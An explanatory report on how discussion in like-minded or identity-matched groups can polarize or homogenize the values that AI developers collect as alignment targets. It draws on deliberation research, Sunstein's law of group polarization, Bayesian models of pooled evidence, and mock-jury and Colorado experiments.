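# Does discussion among similar people distort the values it is meant to elicit for AI?

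## Asking groups what AI should value

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Before engineers can train a chatbot toward such values, someone has to decide what they are. Developers have mostly done this themselves, with advice from lawyers and other experts, but since 2023 several have also asked the public. Some run surveys, while others have small groups discuss the question and turn what they say into rules or training signals. Developers use discussion partly because it changes people's minds. But when group members are similar, discussion may make their views more extreme or more alike for reasons that have little to do with the arguments anyone made. A developer who trains a model on the group's answers would then be training it partly on those effects.

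### What an alignment target is

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides alignment into three steps: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an alignment target, and training a model on the target. It defines an alignment target as a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to increase. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term much more loosely, for the range of futures that any powerful system, whether a government or an AI, aims to create. This report uses the term in a sense close to the first, to mean the set of values, rules or ratings that developers train or instruct an AI system to follow.

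The most visible kind is a written document. Anthropic uses a long one to help train its model Claude, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behavior. Constitutional AI is one method of training a model on such a document, and *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it in two steps. The model first learns from example responses that an AI has criticized and revised using excerpts from the document. It then goes through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the document replaces human raters as the source of feedback. People can read a constitution, cite it and argue with it. Klingefjord and colleagues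 say its weakness is vagueness, because several principles may apply to the same answer and the document often gives no way to choose between them.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably the most common approach to alignment. In this method, people compare or rank a model's possible responses. Engineers use the comparisons to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would score a new response, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses earn high predicted scores. Because nobody has to write down a value at any point, the method is easy to apply but hard to inspect. Beltoft and colleagues object that the values stay unstated and that the model inherits the biases of whoever supplied the comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the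 more basic objection that researchers who encode preferences this way seldom define "values" at all.

A target can also start from a statement that a group has agreed on. The Habermas Machine, for example, uses language models to look for common ground. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the members of a group write down their opinions and a language model drafts 16 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members then rank the four themselves, and the same voting rule selects the group's statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. An engineer who reads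 the winning statement as a list of the members' convictions may therefore be reading too much into it.

In practice, projects often turn one kind of target into another. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software found two clusters of voters, and the researchers kept the statements that enough people in both clusters supported, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the resulting constitution. This excluded statements that divided the clusters, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty first. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) collected ratings from roughly 1,000 people in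 19 countries, who each ranked four responses to a series of prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with what the Model Spec implied, found agreement about 80 percent of the time, and drafted changes to the Spec where the two differed.

### Why some projects want people to talk

OpenAI's participants never met and judged each case alone. OpenAI lists this as a limit of the exercise, because people could approve of a behavior without weighing its possible downsides, and says better methods would need "more time for deliberation". Deliberation here means discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against, usually with rules, information and a moderator. The best-known format is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative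 Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that an ordinary poll adds up opinions people formed in isolation, sometimes on the spot, while a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the issue. It also points out that this public is hypothetical and better informed than the people who will actually use the product, and that the organizers still choose the options participants discuss.

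AI companies have been persuaded to fund this kind of discussion. In November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a deliberative poll of 503 people from the United States and India about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab described the format in *People Shaping AI* as going beyond surveys and focus groups to capture informed opinion. Meta wrote in *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* that it wanted the public's "considered feedback" on product and policy decisions with difficult tradeoffs.

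Another advantage of discussion is that people explain their views. An engineer can see from a rating of 2 out of 7 that someone disliked a response, but can learn why from a conversation. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, adds that hearing other perspectives can help people understand their own preferences, and that surveys and votes rarely offer this opportunity.

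Discussion can also change what the ratings mean. The urban project Street Review collected judgments of the same visual material from individuals and again after structured small-group discussion. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports that the group results were not simple averages of the individual ones. In several cases people reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different details, and some revised their earlier scores. So people may be answering a slightly different question after discussion, even when the wording on the form is identical. That may be an improvement, but a developer cannot treat discussion as a neutral way to collect the values people already hold.

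A project can also seek considered answers without group discussion. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans one at a time about what mattered to them in difficult cases, such as advice on abortion, and then asked them which of two values was wiser in a given context. Participants said they were clearer afterward about what was important to them. These interviews lack the live exchange with people who disagree, which is much of what advocates of deliberation want.

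Some projects instead group similar people on purpose. Bergman and colleagues held separate sessions for four communities in the United States. They observed that AI systems often do disproportionate harm to historically marginalized people, whom developers rarely consult and often treat as "edge cases". A session made up of one community puts its experience at the center of the conversation. Research on deliberation offers another argument for such sessions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, note that in group discussion some people are less assertive than others, or get less of a hearing, and that these are often the socially disadvantaged. Holding a session only for women, for example, prevents them from deferring to men in the group. Anthropic considered recruiting participants through affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but settled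 on a representative national sample as a manageable first step.

### Shared opinion and shared identity

Researchers who study group discussion have long warned about what happens when similar people talk, so sessions for a single community raise a worry. But "similar" can mean two things. Members of a like-minded group, often called an enclave, held similar opinions on the issue before they talked. Members of an identity-matched group share a trait such as gender or ethnicity, whatever their opinions.

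One of the AI projects grouped people by demographics and the other by opinion. Bergman and colleagues recruited participants for each session by one demographic trait and otherwise sought variety in age, area of residence and household income. They did not select people for their views about chatbots. In Anthropic's project, the Polis software grouped people only by how they voted, so either of its two clusters could include any mix of ages and ethnicities.

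Identity-matched groups are easy to confuse with like-minded ones because the two often coincide in ordinary life. Luskin and colleagues describe the people who take part in most everyday discussions as both demographically similar and like-minded. Recruiting by ethnicity or gender separates these traits at least partly, and how much depends on the question. Eight women might be like-minded on one question, agreeing almost completely that a chatbot should not repeat a sexist stereotype, but split down the middle on whether it should give medical advice.

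The classic worry is that a group moves further toward the side it already favors. That worry does not apply to a group that favors neither side, so experiments that sort people by opinion provide little evidence about groups whose members share an identity but disagree. These experiments also cannot rule out effects of shared identity itself. People who share a background may speak more frankly with one another, or may feel more pressure not to disagree, and a study of strangers who merely agree about taxes or immigration would detect neither effect. To learn whether members of an identity-matched group also share opinions, a researcher has to ask for their opinions before the discussion starts.

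### Measuring what the talk did

Discussion can change a group's views in several ways, which researchers do not always distinguish. In group polarization, the group's average view moves further toward the side it already leaned to. In homogenization, members' views become more alike. In hardening, members become more certain of their views or more committed to them, whether or not their positions change.

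The word "polarization" is especially confusing because in political commentary it usually means that two camps are drifting apart. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* uses it in roughly that sense when it reports that groups using the Habermas Machine converged on a common position and so became less polarized. Small-group researchers call that convergence homogenization. In their terms, a group polarizes when its average position becomes more extreme, so it can converge and polarize in the same discussion.

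Luskin and colleagues give exact measures for the first two effects, which they devised for a study of 21 deliberative polls that found little of either on average. They place every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Polarization is then

P = (mean after − mean before) × S

where S is +1 if the group's mean began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. The multiplication by S takes care of direction: P is positive whenever the mean moves toward the nearer end of the scale, whichever end that is, and negative when the group moderates. Homogenization is

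H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

The standard deviation measures how far members' views typically are from their group's average. H is positive when views move closer together and negative when they spread out. H is at most 0.5, which happens when a group starts with half its members at 0 and half at 1 and ends in perfect agreement.

In an invented example, eight people score the proposal that a chatbot should always decline to state a drug dose, from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support.

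| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.725 | about 0.813 |
| Standard deviation | about 0.097 | about 0.060 |

Before discussion, the scores add up to 5.8, so the mean is 0.725. The group leans in favor, so S is +1. After discussion, the scores add up to 6.5 and the mean is about 0.813, so P is about +0.09. The spread, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, falls from about 0.097 to about 0.060, so H is about +0.04. The group has polarized and homogenized, but neither change is large. The mean would have moved as much if seven of the eight people had each raised their score by 0.1.

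These measures cannot detect hardening, because a person who scores 0.8 with little conviction and later scores 0.8 with total conviction has the same score both times. Detecting it requires a separate survey question about how sure people are. The measures also don't show who moved where. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of simply shifting together. In the eight-person example, everyone may have stayed put or edged upward. Alternatively, the keenest supporter may have dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 while the two most doubtful members jumped from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other five ended at 0.8. The second case involves much more rethinking, but it produces the same two lists of scores, and so the same P and H.

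Above all, the numbers do not show whether the change was an error. One of the eight might have been a pharmacist who explained how small the margin can be between a useful dose and a harmful one, which the others had not known and which gave them a good reason to change their minds. Or perhaps nobody said anything new, and the two people at 0.6 moved up because they could see that they differed from the rest. In both cases, P is +0.09 and H is +0.04. Luskin and colleagues reserve the word "distortion" for change that takes people away from the views they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and nobody can calculate those views from the before and after scores.

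## Why talk among similar people moves opinions, and when that is an error

Whether a group's shift is an error depends largely on what caused it, and psychologists have argued about the cause since the 1960s. The argument began with experiments in which James Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management a series of dilemmas, such as whether a person should leave a secure job for life to join a new company with an uncertain future. The students said how good the company's prospects would have to be before they would advise the move, first alone, then as a group that had to agree, then alone again. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that 12 of the 13 groups shifted toward riskier advice. In private afterward, 39 percent of the students had moved toward risk, 16 percent had moved toward caution, and the rest had not changed. Later researchers found shifts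 toward caution on other questions, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on how the members leaned at the start, and it was larger in groups with a stronger initial leaning.

### Four explanations for the shift

Opinions may move because the members hear a lopsided set of arguments. People who lean toward a position usually know more reasons for it than against it, and different people know different reasons. Suppose each of five people knows two arguments for letting a chatbot discuss drug doses and one argument against. If the favorable arguments are all different but everyone has the same objection, each person will know ten arguments for and one against by the end of the conversation. Someone who weighs them fairly will become more favorable, even without wanting to please anybody.

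If people shift because of the arguments they hear, the shift should be largest on unfamiliar questions, where each person starts with only a few of the arguments. A group that hears good new arguments for the other side should move back toward that side. And if a group is split between two camps, the camps should move closer together, because each knows things the other doesn't.

The social comparison explanation is that people want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. Where people admire boldness, most like to think of themselves as a little bolder than average. When they hear what others say, some discover that they are not, and they shift to bolder answers. This differs from conformity, which would draw people toward the group's average without changing it.

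If comparison is enough to move opinions, people should shift after learning what others think, even when nobody gives a reason. Sunstein cites 1967 work by Teger and Pruitt in which exposure to other people's positions alone produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. He also points out that this doesn't settle the matter, because a person may treat the others' positions as a clue to the right answer rather than as a standard to live up to.

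The two explanations conflict most clearly over groups that contain two opposing camps. The social comparison account predicts that the camps will drift further apart, while the account based on exchanging arguments predicts that they will move closer. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in such groups. The camps moved much closer together, and they moved least on the popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments before. Some ordinary polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. Sunstein describes a study of the same design in which groups of six converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on public controversies, such as capital punishment.

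Results like these persuaded some researchers that arguments alone explained the shift. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends that view against Sanders and Baron, who held that comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make shifting easier. Sunstein, citing Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments on both mechanisms, reports "massive support" for each. This is a problem for anyone collecting values, because a single conversation can contain both new arguments, which can be good reasons to change one's mind, and a wish to look bold, which is not a good reason.

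Another possibility is that people start with moderate views because they are unsure, and become surer when they find that others agree. Sunstein (2002), in *on a danger of deliberative democracy*, cites experiments by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people's views became more extreme simply because they learned that others shared them. This effect requires neither new arguments nor a wish to impress. Unlike social comparison, it implies that even the most extreme member, who has nobody to catch up with, should become more extreme on learning that the rest agree. Members should also become more certain of their views as they shift.

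*Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2004) draws on research by Heath and Gonzalez, who found that talking with others made people more confident in their decisions but did not improve the decisions. Repetition also seems to make people's views more extreme, even though repeating an argument adds no new reason to accept it. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

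The last of the four explanations is that people identify with the group. According to self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group move toward what they take to be its typical view. When the group leans one way, members think the typical view is more extreme than the true average, so moving toward it makes the average more extreme. If the theory is right, reminding people of their membership should increase the shift.

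Sunstein describes an experiment in which Spears, Lee and Lee tested this by having psychology students discuss topics such as affirmative action and nuclear power. Some sat in separate rooms and communicated by computer, while others faced one another in a single office. The experimenters told some students that they were taking part as members of a group of first-year psychologists, and treated others as individuals. They told everyone that people like them tended to favor a particular side. Polarization was greatest among students who sat apart and thought of themselves as group members, and least among those who sat apart and thought of themselves as individuals. In the shared office, the instructions made no significant difference.

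Of the four explanations, this one is the most relevant to identity-matched groups, because in it the shared trait is itself part of what moves opinions. But the students knew which way people like them were supposed to lean. Women who don't know what women typically think about a chatbot's medical advice have no typical view to move toward, at least until someone in the group suggests one.

Some researchers have looked for simpler explanations. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose that groups may polarize because people with extreme views are more stubborn. Suppose three people score a proposal at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If the two moderates move halfway to the average and the third doesn't move, the scores become 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9. The average rises to about 0.73, even though nobody wanted to be more extreme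 and two of the three were trying to compromise. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) presents a model in which the consensus falls midway between the two members whose positions sound most alike, so the group becomes more extreme whenever the differences among its more extreme members sound smaller than they are.

### Sunstein's law

Sunstein's 1999 paper turned this literature into a warning about democratic institutions. His law of group polarization holds that deliberating groups normally polarize, and he applied it to juries, courts, legislatures, political parties and internet forums. He also suggested that a group that meets regularly might shift a little each time, until its members hold positions none of them would have accepted at the start. He said this was a thought experiment, and he knew of no study that had followed groups in this way.

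Sunstein uses "law" to mean a statistical regularity with a good many exceptions. Groups may not polarize if the people defending the majority view argue badly or an outlier argues well, and they tend to move toward the middle if their members come equally from two opposing sides. People who have already thought hard about a question seldom change their views much. Still, the pattern is common. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports evidence from hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries, and a later experiment with liberals and conservatives in Colorado fits the pattern.

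On some questions, one side has an advantage in almost any group. Sunstein and his coauthors found that when mock juries set punitive damages against companies, discussion raised the awards well beyond what the law of polarization would predict, apparently because it is easier to argue for a higher figure than a lower one. In 27 percent of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any juror had favored beforehand. Groups that write rules for chatbots might be biased toward caution in a similar way, because few people like to argue for the option that sounds more dangerous.

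Sunstein thought polarization raised severe doubts about deliberation when a question has a correct answer and the purpose of talking is to find it. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) argue in *Extremism and Social Learning* that if discussion makes liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, it is unlikely to be improving the views of both groups. But Sunstein saw no difficulty when the purpose is to make a decision fairly and there may be no correct answer.

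Sunstein did not think extreme views were wrong as such, and he suggested that group polarization had probably helped the movement against slavery. He also did not want to abolish like-minded groups, since they let people of low status develop ideas that deserve a hearing. His remedy was to make sure members hear opposing arguments at some point. The organizers have to choose which opposing views to include, and he thought people can often recognize a reasonable view without knowing which view is right.

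Sunstein attributed the lack of systematic polarization in deliberative polls mainly to their balanced briefing materials, which supply arguments that participants might not have thought of. On his account, then, the law applies to groups that rely on what their members already know and believe.

### Social dynamics and weighing the merits

Luskin and colleagues instead distinguish social dynamics from weighing the merits. Social dynamics are the effects of people dealing with one another, as when they seek approval, avoid disagreement or defer to the most confident speaker. These should generally make members' views more alike and their average view more extreme, whatever the topic. Weighing the merits means considering arguments and evidence earnestly and with an open mind. It should move each person toward her full-consideration attitude, the view she would hold with unlimited information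 and reflection.

Luskin and colleagues define this as the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests, so it is not simply whatever an expert would prescribe for her. They need only suppose that it exists. They define how appropriate an attitude is for the person who holds it as

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

where A is her attitude on the scale from 0 to 1 and A* is her full-consideration attitude. Suppose she moves from 0.7 to 0.8. If her full-consideration attitude is 0.9, the appropriateness of her view rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If it is 0.5, the same move lowers the appropriateness from 0.8 to 0.7 and counts as a distortion.

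Honest weighing can produce polarization because some people start with views more moderate than they would hold on full consideration. Outside influences can distort views in either direction before discussion begins. Partisan media, segregated neighborhoods and conversations with similar friends can push opinions further toward the extremes than full consideration would. Luskin and colleagues call these forces centrifugal. Other forces are centripetal, since people who have paid no attention to an issue, or know nothing about it, tend to stay near the middle. Someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot should remember private conversations might answer 0.55 because she has no real opinion. If she then learns how the feature works and decides that she objects strongly, her move away from the middle corrects an answer that was too moderate. On a bitterly partisan question, careful thought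 may well move people toward the middle.

Luskin and colleagues see no reason to expect either kind of force to be much stronger in general, so they expect honest weighing to polarize groups about half the time. From this they derive a rough test. If most groups in a large collection polarize strongly, social dynamics are probably the cause, and if outward and inward shifts roughly balance, the participants have probably been weighing the merits. Their 21 deliberative polls did well on this test.

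The test has limits that matter for smaller projects. A balance could also arise if honest weighing moved people toward the middle while social pressure pushed them back out. More importantly, the argument relies on having many topics, some of them stale controversies and others new to most participants. A project that asks every group about AI may have mostly new topics. People could then start too close to the middle on nearly everything, and consistent polarization would be the expected result of good deliberation.

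The one-sided pool of arguments is hard to place in this scheme. Members of a like-minded group may weigh every argument they hear honestly and still go wrong, because they hear so few from the other side. Sunstein likewise says that a limited pool would polarize even a group of equals who sincerely wanted the truth. Luskin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by definition, since they count a discussion as deliberation only if the arguments are not all on one side. They also say that a mixed group with plenty of balanced information is less likely to overlook something relevant. They and Sunstein disagree less than they may seem to, since both would worry about a like-minded group that had only its own members' knowledge to go on.

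### When moving outward is the right answer

Sometimes a group ought to end up more extreme than any of its members. Suppose that five people are considering a factual claim, for example that a certain warning message reduces overdoses. Each starts at even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Each person's odds are therefore 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 percent. If they share what they know, they should multiply:

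1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The odds are now 32 to 1, or 97 percent. Averaging the five opinions would give 67 percent and ignore most of the evidence. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, gives the general formula for calculating the group's belief from the members' beliefs and their shared starting point. The formula requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another, given whether the claim is true.

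Now suppose that all five had read the same article. They have only one piece of evidence among them, so the right answer stays at 67 percent, and multiplying their odds to reach 97 percent would be an error. If three had read one article and two had read another, independent one, the correct odds would be 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In all these cases each person starts at 67 percent and can honestly report that belief to the others. Whether 97 percent is correct depends on where the beliefs came from, and people who state only their conclusions leave that out.

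Pooling can also move an estimate of a quantity. In an example from Glaeser and Sunstein, three people estimate a number they expect to be about zero, and they give this expectation as much weight as four readings. They then receive separate readings of 0, 1 and 2. Alone, each averages one reading with four zeros, so their estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together, they average all three readings with the four zeros and get 3/7, or about 0.43. The group's estimate is higher than any member's because each member, with only one reading, relied more on the expectation of zero.

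Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, work out the general case. They assume that individuals and groups are rational and want the same things, but that groups know more. Under conditions they specify, the best decisions vary more for groups than for individuals. An investment example from Sobel's earlier paper shows why. A cautious investor with one encouraging report about a risky asset may buy only a little. If several investors find that they each have an independent encouraging report, they should put in more than any of them would have alone.

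But pooling information doesn't always make a group's view more extreme. In another of Sobel's examples, people guess the number of balls in an urn. If their information is as likely to be too high as too low, and nobody has adjusted a guess toward a prior expectation, then a group whose members all guess 200 should also guess 200. Agreement makes them more certain of the number but gives them no reason to raise it. The investor took a moderate position to hedge between buying and not buying, whereas the people here guessed 200 because it was their best estimate.

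Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, shows that an outsider can infer little from positions alone, because without some assumption about who knew what, almost any combination of individual recommendations and group decision could be rational. A version of an example from his 2006 paper illustrates why. Five people each see one of five tossed coins and are asked whether the number of heads is even. Seeing one coin doesn't help, so each person says 50 percent, but if they share what they saw, they know the answer for certain.

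This defense of polarization is sound, but it covers only groups whose members have separate information and share it. Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that ordinary conversation meets these conditions, since groups polarize even when they exchange very little information. They propose that people are often "Credulous Bayesians", who update on what they hear but treat every opinion as unbiased and independent. Such people make too little allowance for the possibility that their neighbors share the same sources, that the group is unrepresentative, or that speakers are trying to fit in or to mislead. In their model, adding members to a credulous group can make its conclusions less accurate, because each new member repeats the shared error and the others count it as independent confirmation. Bringing in people with different sources helps credulous groups more than it would help perfect reasoners.

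Even perfect reasoners learn little from each other if they see only each other's choices. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) proves that, in its model, the actions of a group of n people reveal at most 4/n of their private information, which is 4 percent for a group of 100. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a group has. It may be an especially poor guide in a like-minded group, where members probably read and watch similar things.

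### Whether the defense extends to values

The models of Sobel and of Roux and Sobel assume that everyone wants the same thing and differs only in what they know. Sobel stresses that this differs from combining preferences. If every member prefers one option to another because of what they value, most theorists would say the group should too. If they prefer it only because they know too little, pooling their knowledge may rightly lead them to the other option. For example, five people might favor a mild rule for a chatbot feature because none of them knows how often it does harm. After sharing what they know, they may have good reason to favor a strict rule. But agreement gives them no such reason if they all favor the mild rule because it reflects what they care about.

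Much of what people call a value judgment depends on facts. Whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss drug doses depends partly on how often people misuse the answer and on where they turn if it refuses. Sunstein argues in *Group Judgments* that groups which mishandle simple facts will probably mishandle disputed values too, in part because the values rest on factual claims. By the same reasoning, independent facts can justify changing a value judgment, but if five people in a group have read the same alarming story, the group should count it as one piece of evidence.

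It is harder to say what would count as independent evidence about the priority itself. Firsthand experience is the best candidate. Someone whom a chatbot has humiliated or misled can tell others things about what is at stake that they could not have worked out for themselves, and a second person with a separate experience adds to that evidence. Another candidate is the considered judgment of someone who cares about the same things I do. If she has thought about a question for years and I have not, her conclusion is some evidence of what I would conclude with more reflection. This makes people similar to me useful guides, but it also makes them less independent of one another, since the upbringing and experiences that gave them my values may have given them the same blind spots. After the first few people, each additional judgment therefore adds less evidence.

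Even independent evidence may support more certainty without supporting a stronger priority. Suppose five people each rate the importance of privacy at 7 out of 10, well above most other concerns but below safety. Finding that they agree might make them surer that 7 is right, or surer that people like them care about privacy, but it gives them no reason to move to 9. As in the urn example, there is an exception if each had really thought 9 but said 7 out of doubt, because agreement could properly remove that doubt. A rating scale cannot distinguish a person torn between two extremes from one confident that the middle is correct, and only the first has reason to move outward when others agree.

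All of this assumes that there is a full-consideration attitude to get closer to. People may instead form some of their values while answering the question, especially about technology they have hardly used. Sunstein gives the example of a group whose members favor more job opportunities for women but are skeptical of "feminism". If they discuss job opportunities, they may become so committed to them that they embrace feminism, and if they discuss feminism, they may end up doubting the case for the job opportunities. He adds that people who try to make their judgments consistent would be less vulnerable to this. Yet two conversations might leave the same people with conflicting sets of views, each consistent and sincere. Then there would be no single full-consideration attitude, and "distortion" in the sense of Luskin and colleagues would have no definite meaning for that question.

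Some criticisms hold regardless of where values come from. Counting one article five times is a mistake about evidence, and so is believing that everyone agrees when half the room has kept quiet. A person can also judge the cause of her own change. If she learned that she had changed her view mainly to avoid looking timid, she might well want to change it back, but she would probably not mind learning that a stranger's story had changed it. And if a group would have reached the opposite answer after an equally fair conversation that began from a different wording, its answer is better evidence about the session than about the people in it.

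Sunstein's claim that polarization is not a problem when the aim is fairness seems too strong. If people stay silent for fear of disapproval, or the organizer's wording determines which way the group moves, the members have not had an equal say, even if the question has no correct answer.

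## Experiments where like-minded people talk without a moderator

In most of the experiments behind Sunstein's law, similar people talked in a room without a moderator. Nobody gave them opposing arguments or made sure that quiet members spoke. A developer who invited a few like-minded users to a video call and recorded what they decided would be running a similar session, so these experiments are the best guide to what could go wrong.

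### From risky choices to mock juries

In 1961, James Stoner's management students gave bolder advice about imaginary people's dilemmas after discussing them. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni studied real political opinions. They asked French secondary-school students about President Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, had them discuss the questions in small groups, and asked again. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) summarizes such results as showing that positive opinions became more positive, and that people who disliked American foreign policy disliked it more after talking to others who felt the same. So the effect extended beyond advice about risky choices.

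Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman's *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which 3,048 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, served on 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Exxon helped pay for the research. Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases against a company. The jurors watched a video, read the case and wrote down their own judgments, and then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. They did this twice, once to rate how severely to punish the company on a scale from 0 to 8, and once to set punitive damages in dollars.

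On the punishment scale, juries gave more extreme ratings than individuals. Their average rating was lower in each of the five mildest cases and higher in each of the other ten. These shifts were small, about a third of a point on average. The dollar awards shifted much more, and mostly upward. In the five cases with the highest awards, juries gave about five times as much as the typical individual had favored. In the harshest case, where a seaman was injured by molten sulphur, the median rose from $1.5 million among individuals to $10 million among juries.

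Schkade and colleagues think the same modest shift in moral judgment caused both results, and that the dollar scale magnified it because it has no upper limit. Even juries that agreed exactly on the severity of the punishment had trouble turning it into money. Among those that settled on a rating of 4, labeled "substantial" on the form, the middle 80 percent of awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million. *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), which reports the dollar results, calls the rise a "severity shift". A project might see a similar magnification if it asked groups how many months a chatbot should store a conversation, instead of how strongly they object to storage on a scale of 1 to 7.

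The experimenters formed these juries at random, and the members were like-minded only because most people saw the cases in much the same way. In an earlier study of 899 individuals, the same researchers had found so much agreement that they expected all-male, all-female, all-rich and all-poor juries to rank the cases similarly. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions on every question, and a group of women may lean the same way as a group of men.

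In the jury study, however, the experimenters compared each verdict with the jurors' earlier private judgments but did not ask jurors to repeat those judgments on the same scale afterward. Some jurors may have accepted a verdict they disliked because the half hour was running out.

### The Colorado experiment

Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie later ran an experiment that did select people for their politics and ask for their private opinions afterward. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that they recruited 63 adults from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They screened people for ideology and formed five liberal groups and five conservative ones, with about six members each.

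The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practice affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Members first rated each proposal privately from 1 to 10, where 10 was the strongest support. Each group then discussed each issue for 15 minutes and tried to reach a consensus. Afterward, members privately rated the proposals again.

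| Average private rating | Boulder, before | Boulder, after | Colorado Springs, before | Colorado Springs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming treaty | 9.19 | 9.44 | 5.13 | 2.97 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81 | 6.38 | 2.84 | 1.61 |
| Civil unions | 9.22 | 9.69 | 2.48 | 2.19 |
| All three issues | 8.07 | 8.50 | 3.48 | 2.26 |

On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Polarization appeared in 26 of the 30 discussions, and the gap between the two cities grew from 4.59 points to 6.24. Opinions within each group also tended to converge, and the median standard deviation within groups fell from 1.17 to 0.69.

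Converting these numbers to the 0-to-1 scale that Luskin and colleagues use makes them easier to compare with other studies. If each city counts as one group, P averages about +0.09 across the six pairs of ratings. The fall in the median standard deviation is equivalent to an H of about +0.05. Both are close to the figures in the invented example of eight people discussing drug doses. The jury shifts on the punishment scale were about 0.04, less than half of P, although they compare verdicts with opinions.

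Conservatives shifted by 1.22 points on average and liberals by 0.43. More than 40 percent of the growth in the gap between them came from the conservatives' view of the climate treaty. They started close to the scale's midpoint of 5.5 and ended firmly opposed. This fits poorly with the usual rule that groups with a stronger initial leaning shift further. It also means that a group can still shift when its average in the first survey is nearly neutral.

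Part of the difference between the cities comes from the scale's upper limit of 10. Liberals began at 9.19 on the treaty and 9.22 on civil unions, so neither average could have risen by much more than 0.8. If some of them became more committed to the treaty than a rating of 10 can express, the survey could not record it. But liberals had plenty of room to move on affirmative action and moved only 0.57, so the limit cannot explain the whole difference.

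### What the Colorado design leaves open

The experiment had no mixed groups, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shift happened because the members were like-minded and how much would have happened in any group of strangers who discussed each issue for 15 minutes. It also had no control group of people who answered both surveys but skipped the discussion. Some people may give different answers the second time because they have been thinking about the question, or because people's answers on a ten-point scale vary from one survey to the next.

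The fall in disagreement is even harder to interpret, because the researchers had asked the groups to agree. People who have just spent 15 minutes working out a common position may feel some obligation to stand by it. Ratings also have less room to differ when they are close to 1 or 10, so a group could look more united partly because its members had reached the end of the scale.

The sample was also only ten groups, and each group discussed all three issues. A talkative member could have swayed the same group three times, so the 30 discussions are not independent tests.

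In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie emphasize that people's opinions became more extreme and more alike even in private, anonymous ratings. So participants were not just going along with the group while others were watching. But these ratings do not show that participants had good reasons for changing their minds, or that the change lasted beyond that day.

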